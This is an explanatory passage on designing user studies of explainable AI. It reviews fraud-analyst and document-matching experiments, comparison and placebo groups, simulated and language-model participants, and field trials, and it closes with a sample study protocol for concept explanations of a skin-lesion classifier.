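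Extra trials help more in some laboratory experiments. In an analysis described in *How Many Participants?*, 20 people doing 10 trials each, or 8 people doing 50, gave enough power to detect a large effect on attention. But such experiments often repeat the same simple stimulus, whereas a dermatologist who has already diagnosed a photograph will probably remember it. For reaction-time experiments with words, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 answers per condition, for example from 40 people and 40 words. Each group of six doctors gave 60 answers. The two kinds of task aren't directly comparable, but few clinics could spare their staff for a session long enough to collect 1,600 answers from each group.

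Several hospitals could also pool their doctors. Pooling assumes that the hospitals use the same procedure and that the explanation has a similar effect at each one. If researchers assign whole hospitals to one condition, the design effect applies again. With 20 doctors per hospital and an ICC of only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the study needs almost twice as many doctors. Having both conditions at every hospital is usually better, because differences in average skill between hospitals then largely cancel out.

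Researchers should still check whether the effect differs between hospitals. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* reports a study with participants in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, and the researchers tested whether adding the site to their statistical models improved them. A check like this can reveal a large difference between hospitals, but three hospitals are a very small sample for predicting the effect at a fourth.

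## Designs that come closer to real use

Researchers who can find only a few experts can ask each one to make hundreds of decisions instead of ten. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, did this with three professional fraud analysts, who together reviewed 3,500 payments to an online shop.

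### Professionals doing their own job

The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Feedzai, used past payments that the shop's model had rated neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. Analysts review payments like these at work. They could approve a payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

The study tested lists of input features, not concept explanations. The lists showed the six features that had most affected the model's risk score, according to one of three standard methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME). In two further conditions, the lists contained random features or useless ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

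| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost through mistakes | Average seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and risk score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Details, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Details, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
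| Details, score and useless features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate. None of the explanations significantly improved their decisions further, and the three real explanation methods, taken together, slowed them down. Lists of random features did about as well as real explanations.

The revenue column shows why the choice of outcome matters. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, so someone who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 order cost the shop $300, while blocking a genuine one cost $80 in present and future sales. At those costs, approving everything would have lost about 13% of revenue (if fraudulent and genuine orders were worth the same on average), so the analysts' reviews were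 useful.

An earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), reached a different conclusion with the same analysts and payments to the same shop. The risk score made the analysts less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the loss. But half of the payments in that study were fraudulent, the analysts couldn't pass any on, and all mistakes counted equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different results to changes like these. They may be right, but they changed several things at once, and the analysts had more practice by the second study, so we can't tell which change mattered.

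The analysts also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, first with the payment details alone, then with the score added, and finally with the explanations too. Some of the improvement with the score might therefore come from practice. But practice should have made the analysts faster, so it doesn't explain why the explanations slowed them down.

Another Carnegie Mellon team, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), wanted to help editors match submitted papers to suitable reviewers, but began with stand-ins for those editors. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, they analysed the answers of 271 people on Prolific, who read a short summary and chose which of three news articles it described. A model gave each article a similarity score. On the hard questions, the highest-scoring article was the right one only a third of the time, no better than guessing.

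People who saw only the scores got 46.6% of the hard questions right. Those who also saw which words had affected the scores (highlighted by SHAP, a standard explanation method) got 35.2% right. People did best, at 58.6%, with highlights the team had designed to show which sentences in each article matched the summary. Most people in every group with highlights said the highlights were helpful, including in the groups that the highlights had made less accurate.

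These weren't concept explanations either, and the most successful highlights didn't explain the model at all. The task may also have favoured those highlights. To make sure each question had one right answer, the researchers added a detail to the summary that appeared only in the right article, and highlighting matching sentences helps readers find such a detail. An editor choosing a reviewer has no such detail to look for, and several reviewers may be suitable.

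Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, explain why the two projects started with different participants. The fraud team had access to real analysts and worked with them from the start, but the analysts had to take time from their normal work, which made the study hard to organise. For peer review, the researchers therefore tested their methods on lay people first and planned to move to more realistic settings later.

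### What each comparison group adds

Testing professionals on their own task doesn't help much if the study has the wrong comparison groups. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists predicted which patients would run short of oxygen during surgery. They did better with an AI's predictions and explanations than without any help, but nobody saw the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

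The four groups in the bird study by Bogani and colleagues avoid this problem. The total benefit of editable concepts is the sum of three differences:

| Comparison | What it measures | Result with birds |
|---|---|---|
| Label only minus no support | Effect of the AI's answer | +6 points |
| Fixed concepts minus label only | Effect of showing the concepts | +3 points |
| Editable concepts minus fixed concepts | Effect of being able to change them | +1 point |

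Together these three differences make up the ten-point advantage over working unaided, though none was statistically significant on its own. If Bogani and colleagues had compared only editable concepts with no support, readers might have credited the concepts with all ten points, although more than half came from the AI's answer. But a study with four groups needs at least twice as many people as a study with two.

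Even these groups can't show whether the content of the concepts matters, because any row of boxes might make people look at a bird for longer. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* warns that researchers who don't first check that an explanation reflects the model may measure only a placebo effect. The fraud study tested for this with random and useless features.

A study of a CBM could include a placebo group that sees boxes belonging to a different bird. Experts would probably notice, just as the fraud analysts rated the random and useless lists as poorer information. A subtler placebo would be an accurate description of the bird by an ornithologist who hasn't seen what the model detected. If people did equally well with that, the concepts would be helping by reminding them where to look, rather than by explaining the model. Someone responsible for approving the model should care about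 this difference, even if a birdwatcher might not.

### Running the same study on lay people and experts

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found that only 12 of the 41 papers it reviewed had tested the domain experts their systems were meant for. It also looked at why studies disagree about automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's recommendation without proper scrutiny. The four studies that didn't find this bias all had domain experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, while five of the nine that found it used Mechanical Turk workers with no stake in the task.

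This suggests that crowdworkers rely on AI more than professionals do, but the studies also differed in their systems, cases and measures. The survey recommends repeating existing studies with different groups of users, and backing up participants' ratings of their own knowledge with evidence such as qualifications, job and years of experience. This evidence is imperfect too, since a doctor may have practised for 20 years and seen few melanomas.

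If both groups see the same images, model and explanations, researchers can calculate how far the benefit differs between them:

difference in benefit = (experts with concepts − experts without) − (lay people with concepts − lay people without)

Estimating this difference takes many experts. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in every group, a study with 20 experts and 200 lay people in each condition could reliably detect a difference in benefit only if it were at least about 9.3 points. An unlimited number of lay people would lower that minimum only to 8.9 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of experts.

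Finding materials that suit both groups can also be hard. Teaching lay people the medical terms in a skin model makes them less like the lay people in other studies. Cases that challenge a consultant may be so hard that everyone else has to guess. Birds are a better subject for this comparison than skin, since many amateurs know them well and beginners can still see features such as a white throat.

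### Simulated users as a first filter

Some researchers screen explanations with simulated users before recruiting anyone. The simplest kind is a small machine-learning model trained to give the right answer from the information a participant would see. Chen and Talwalkar describe a test of this kind on the fraud data. Like the analysts' results, it showed no benefit from the explanations. Such a test shows whether the information on the screen is enough to solve the task, but not whether a person would notice it or know how to use it.

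*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* tested such predictions on people. The simulated user was a decision tree limited to two yes-or-no tests in a row, because the researchers assumed people couldn't learn more complicated rules in one session. The simulations predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. The researchers then gave 156 people on Prolific the same tasks, presented as medical decisions about aliens. The explanations were numerical feature weights, not concept explanations.

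Seven of the 17 differences were significant among all participants, and none was reversed. Among the better-performing half of each group, 13 were significant. This second figure probably overstates the method's success, because selecting the top half after the fact reduces the spread of scores and makes chance differences look more convincing. The researchers had also favoured test questions on which the simulated user showed the predicted effect. But the groups had a median of only ten people, so the study may have missed some real differences.

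The simulation did worst under time pressure, where none of the five differences it predicted between explanations was significant in the full sample. It may therefore be a poor way to choose explanations for a busy clinic.

Language models can also take the place of participants. In *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), language models read concept explanations of text classifiers and then predicted the classifiers' answers to new texts. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7. Three language models ranked the methods for finding concepts in much the same order. According to the paper, however, there is no proof that people would rank them the same way.

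It also found that explanations made no clear difference when the language model could see the class names. If the classifier sorts biographies by profession, a language model can recognise a surgeon's biography without help. The researchers therefore replaced names like "surgeon" with "Class_0", and explanations then clearly helped.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a flaw in this solution. They added a deliberately useless explanation whose concepts were the class names. When the classes were anonymous, it beat every real method because it revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon". With skin images, this would be like explaining a diagnosis of melanoma with a concept called "melanoma". The paper recommends including such an explanation as a check, along with more cases that the classifier gets wrong. It tested language models with at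 most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. But a more capable model could be an even worse stand-in for a participant if it needs less help with the task.

Direct comparisons of language models with people have had mixed results. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, had seven language models repeat a study of explanations about drink-driving limits and chemical safety. The models reproduced most of its conclusions, though the results varied with the model and set-up. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried 14 models on versions of five published studies. In one of these, 70 healthcare professionals had used three kinds of explanation to improve an AI's training data. Twelve of the models tended towards the professionals' ranking, but only five did so reliably. A model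 ranking three explanations at random would get the whole order right one time in six.

Kenny and colleagues also explain that a language model can misjudge people's scores and still rank two explanations correctly, as long as its errors for the two differ by less than the real gap. This condition is hard to meet for concept explanations. In the bird study, fixed concepts beat the label alone by only three points, so a language model that overestimated the label-only score by two points and underestimated the fixed-concept score by two would rank the label alone higher.

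Running the same language model many times doesn't reproduce the variety of real people either. It also can't show whether a dermatologist would ignore the boxes at the end of a long day, or follow the AI because she feared being sued. Simulated users are most useful for finding explanations that contain too little information to help anybody.

### From stored cases to the workplace

A staged programme might begin with simulated users, continue with lay people and then experts, and end with use at work. This saves experts' time, but researchers could reject a good design at any stage. If the design that would work best for dermatologists has an 80% chance of passing each of the three stages before the workplace, it passes all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Designs with technical labels would be especially at risk, because lay people may find the labels confusing. The early stages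 are therefore better for finding faults, such as unreadable boxes, than for choosing the best design.

Even the fraud analysts judged past payments, and they told the researchers how this differed from their job. One found the study much less stressful because there were fewer payments to review in the time available. At work, the analysts also got regular feedback on their mistakes. Some seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would have with live payments.

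A hospital can start by running a model in silent mode, where it analyses new patients' images but doctors don't see the results. This shows how often the model and its concepts are wrong on ordinary images, including blurred ones, without affecting anyone's treatment. It can't show whether the concepts help doctors, since they don't see them. For that, the hospital would need a field trial that randomly assigns patients, doctors or clinics to different versions of the system.

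Assigning patients is the most efficient of these, but what a doctor learns from the concepts can carry over to the next patient. Assigning whole clinics avoids this but requires many clinics. A field trial also tests the whole system as people use it, so if concepts bring no benefit, the researchers may not know whether doctors misunderstood them or never looked at them.

### The case for artificial experiments

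Some studies are unrealistic on purpose. The alien task used alien medicine because nobody has prior knowledge of it, so participants had to rely on the explanations. In a test with doctors, a good explanation might appear useless because the doctors already knew the answer. If researchers want to know whether people can use a certain kind of explanation at all, the alien task may give a clearer result.

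Realism also makes studies smaller and harder to repeat. Amarasinghe and colleagues used all three analysts available to them. They don't name the shop, so another team can't ask it for the same payment data. Because their fraud rate was realistic, each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments, compared with 250 if half the payments had been fraudulent. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the three real explanation methods. With so few cases, this difference could easily be due to chance, or the explanations could have made the analysts miss more fraud.

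The usual reply is that a precise answer is of little use if it doesn't apply to the people who will use the system. The two fraud studies support this, since they reached different conclusions about the same explanations and the same analysts. But they also support the case for more artificial experiments, because an experiment that changed only the share of fraud could show whether this caused the different conclusions.

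Neither kind of study is better for every purpose. It depends on what the researchers want to claim:

| Claim | Suitable study |
|---|---|
| People can notice when a clearly visible concept is wrong | Lay people, many images, known errors |
| Having to study an explanation changes which kind people prefer | A laboratory experiment that varies only how closely people must study it |
| The model's concepts are accurate on a clinic's images | Silent use in that clinic |
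| Concepts help dermatologists more than the diagnosis alone | Dermatologists, stored cases, random assignment |
| Showing concepts leads to fewer missed cancers | A field trial with the clinic's own patients |

A laboratory study can also disprove a general claim. The nutrition experiments, for example, showed that the explanations that do best on proxy tasks are not always the ones that work best for decisions. But researchers need evidence from doctors to claim that an explanation works in a hospital.

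### A protocol for a skin-lesion CBM

Suppose a hospital has a CBM that classifies skin lesions as melanoma or harmless, and wants to know whether showing dermatologists the model's concepts would improve their decisions. The numbers below are invented but plausible.

**Preparation.** The hospital first runs the model on several thousand new images of lesions without showing clinicians its predictions. Researchers select 160 of these lesions at random within four categories: melanomas the model identified, melanomas it missed, harmless lesions it classified correctly and harmless lesions it mistook for melanoma. A laboratory result confirms each melanoma, and a laboratory result or a year of follow-up confirms each harmless lesion. A few medical students then try the interface so that the researchers can fix anything confusing before the dermatologists use it.

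**Participants.** The study recruits 48 dermatologists from several hospitals, none of whom helped build the model. They report their job, years of practice, weekly number of skin-cancer patients, and experience with AI and data analysis. Their accuracy without AI is a more objective measure of skill than these self-reports.

Each dermatologist judges 40 lesions in each of four conditions: no support, label only, fixed concepts and editable concepts. The lesions rotate between conditions so that each lesion appears equally often in every condition, and the order of conditions rotates too. To check for carry-over, the researchers also compare the conditions using only each dermatologist's first 40 lesions, although this comparison is much less precise.

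**Cases and error rate.** Each set of 40 contains 10 melanomas and 30 harmless lesions. The model misses two of the melanomas and raises six false alarms, so it is wrong in 20% of cases. Both melanomas and mistakes are more common than in the clinic, and the researchers tell the dermatologists so. They report results separately for each of the four categories so the hospital can recalculate the results using the rates from the silent run. That calculation assumes dermatologists would behave the same way if mistakes were rarer, which only later use can confirm.

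For each lesion, the dermatologist decides whether to remove it for testing or leave it. She can see the patient's age and history and how long the lesion has been there. The main outcome is the difference in accuracy between the fixed-concepts and label-only conditions. The researchers also record time and calculate a score that penalizes a missed melanoma more than a needless removal. They agree on the weights with dermatologists before collecting data. The fraud team set some of its weights after the experiment, which leaves more room to choose weights that suit the results.

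**Sample size.** The calculation assumes that dermatologists are right about 80% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the model is wrong. It also assumes that the benefit of concepts varies with a standard deviation of 5 points between dermatologists and 10 between lesions. With the usual 80% power, the study could detect these differences between fixed concepts and label only:

| Lesions | Number | Reliably detectable difference |
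|---|---|---|
| All | 160 | About 5 points |
| Those the model gets wrong | 32 | About 11 points |
| Melanomas the model misses | 8 | About 22 points |

The study should therefore detect a moderate improvement in overall accuracy. But it could easily fail to detect a change in how many melanomas the dermatologists catch when the model misses them, which may be the result the hospital cares about most. Including more of these cases would help, but it would also make the model look less reliable than it is.

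At 40 seconds per lesion, each dermatologist would need nearly two hours, probably in two sessions. The study would take about 85 hours of specialists' time, not counting recruitment and training.

A field trial would need to be far larger. If one in 20 lesions were a melanoma and the concepts raised the share of melanomas that doctors caught from 85% to 90%, the hospital would need about 27,000 lesions to detect the improvement reliably, and more if it assigned whole clinics to each group.
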